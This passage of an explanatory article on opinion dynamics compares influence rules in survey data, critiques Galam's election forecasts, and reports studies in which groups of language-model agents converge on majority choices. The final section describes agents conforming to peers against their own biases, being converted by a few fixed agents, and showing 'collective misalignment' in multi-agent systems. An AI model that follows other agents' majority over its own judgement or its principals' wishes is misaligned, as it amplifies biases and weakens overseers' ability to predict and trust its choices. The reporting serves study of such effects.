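| Students: candidate | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.16 |
| Students: fruit and vegetables | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Students: sport | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 1.01 |
| Second group: gun laws | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Second group: terrorism | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Second group: vaccination | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 1.07 |

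The rule of following the majority fit best for all the students' questions, though only by a small margin for candidates and diet. For vaccination, following an expert fit clearly better, and Galesic and Stein suggest this is because people rely on their doctors. No single rule fits every question, so Galam's assumption that all contacts count equally is a reasonable starting point only for some topics.

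The network used for the students' contacts also affected the error on some questions. With the majority rule, the error for voting was 0.90 with contacts measured by phone, 1.04 with contacts the students named, and at least 1.11 with artificial networks. An error of 0.90 on a yes-or-no question corresponds to about 20 per cent wrong answers. For the choice of candidate, the error was 0.57 or 0.58 with every network.

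Random guessing is a weak baseline when so few people change their minds. Predicting that everyone keeps their first answer would be a much stronger one, but Galesic and Stein do not report its error. The errors for the students also include the October survey, which had already been used to choose the parameters.

The second group is a real test on new people, but their contacts did not take part, so participants reported what they thought their friends believed. People may assume that their friends agree with them. Galesic and Stein then linked participants partly by political orientation, so a good prediction could reflect shared political views as easily as influence. In both groups, measuring bias separately helps only as far as those few questions capture it.

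### Galam's election forecasts

Galam is better known for forecasting elections than for any of these tests. *The physics of public opinion* (Brazil, 2020) reports that before the 2005 French referendum on the European constitution, he warned that open debate could turn a large majority in favour into a large majority against. Fifty-five per cent of voters rejected the constitution. In August 2016 he published a paper suggesting that Donald Trump could win the US presidential election, when Hillary Clinton led in the polls and most analysts expected her to win.

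Both forecasts come from the majority-rule model, with a shared prejudice settling ties. In the referendum, the prejudice favoured rejection. In 2016, according to Galam, Trump's provocative statements first reduced his support but also started more debates, which led to more ties that hidden prejudices settled in his favour. Neither forecast used the random-field model's conditions for unanimity and compromise. The two models share some ingredients, such as people who never change their minds, but a correct election forecast does not test each ingredient separately.

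The forecasts are also weak evidence for the majority-rule model. Each has only two possible outcomes, and the model can produce either, depending on which prejudice the forecaster thinks will settle ties. A correct forecast would be stronger evidence if Galam had measured the prejudice and the size of discussion groups before the vote. Predicting the winner's share of the vote would be a better test than predicting the winner, but the simplest form of the model ends in unanimity, not in a split such as 55 per cent to 45. The timing is also imprecise, since Galam estimates that one round of discussion takes from a few days to two weeks. Trump won in 2016 with fewer votes nationally than Clinton, so that result does not show a minority becoming a national majority.

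Before the 2020 election, Galam used the same approach to predict that Trump would win again, but Joe Biden won. A fair assessment of Galam's record would have to include every forecast he published before a vote, even those that attracted no attention afterwards, and compare them with the polls at the time.

Asking people how their contacts will vote can improve a forecast without any model of influence. Brazil reports that before the 2018 US midterm elections, Galesic asked people how they would vote and how their friends and family would vote. The answers about friends and family predicted a Democratic lead of 9 percentage points, the answers about themselves predicted 12, and the actual lead was 8.6. Such questions help even if people don't influence each other, because each respondent reports on several voters.

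### Majorities among language models

Researchers can control what a language model sees far more fully than what a voter hears. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) gave groups of identical AI agents a choice between two meaningless options, such as the letters k and z. One agent at a time received a list of the others' current choices and picked its own, with no instruction to agree. The agents had no memory and could not choose their contacts, and randomly swapping the two letters cancelled any preference between them. The agents' response to the list therefore shows influence, without the selection of contacts and shared bias that complicate the human data.

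For nine of the ten language models tested, all released in 2023 or 2024, the chance of choosing an option followed the mean-field Ising form:

½[1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the group's average choice and β is what De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, equal to nJ/2T in the notation used earlier. The group has no lasting majority below β = 1, which is the same threshold as T = nJ/2. Complete agreement requires a larger β. When a large group of N agents is nearly unanimous, each agent that reconsiders dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so the expected number of dissenters falls below one only when β exceeds ½ ln N. For most language models the force weakened as the group grew, which gives each a critical group size. *Science Advances* published a later version of the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*.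 The middle column below shows that version's figures, as reported in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*.

| Language model | Limit for complete agreement (De Marzo and colleagues) | Limit for a lasting majority (Itkin) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | about 30 (version 3) | about 1,600 (version 3.3) |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
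| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-chat | not tested | none |
| Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 | not tested | none |

The last column comes from *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026). Itkin repeated the experiment and attributes the limit to how well an agent detects a weak majority in a long list. All six language models Itkin tested detected a 75 to 25 majority in lists of any length, but some became worse at detecting smaller leads as the list grew. When Itkin gave GPT-4o the totals as well as the list, its majority force stopped falling and its limit disappeared.

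The explanation may be incomplete. When Itkin asked GPT-4o only which option was more common, its accuracy did not decline as the list grew longer, and De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference in simple counting tasks. GPT-4o may therefore be able to count the list when asked to, but not do so when choosing an option. The two columns also measure different things, because Itkin puts the limit where the force falls to 1. DeepSeek's force stays at about 1.9, which is enough to sustain a majority of 97 per cent in a group of any size. Under the stricter standard of complete agreement, the limit would be about 45 agents.

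The agents behave more like Galam's biased people when the options mean something. De Marzo and colleagues found that most language models strongly preferred "yes" to "no", so they had to use neutral letters to get the simple curve. A follow-up preprint, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opinions, as Dolan (2026) describes in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*. Each agent's choice combined its own bias with a pull towards the majority. Groups of 50 often settled for a long time on an opinion that went against their members' biases. A few agents with a fixed opinion could convert the rest, which kept the new opinion after the researchers removed those few, as expected with hysteresis.

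Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction between language models can strengthen or reverse their individual biases or create new ones, and that these effects can change with group size, though not in simple proportion to it.
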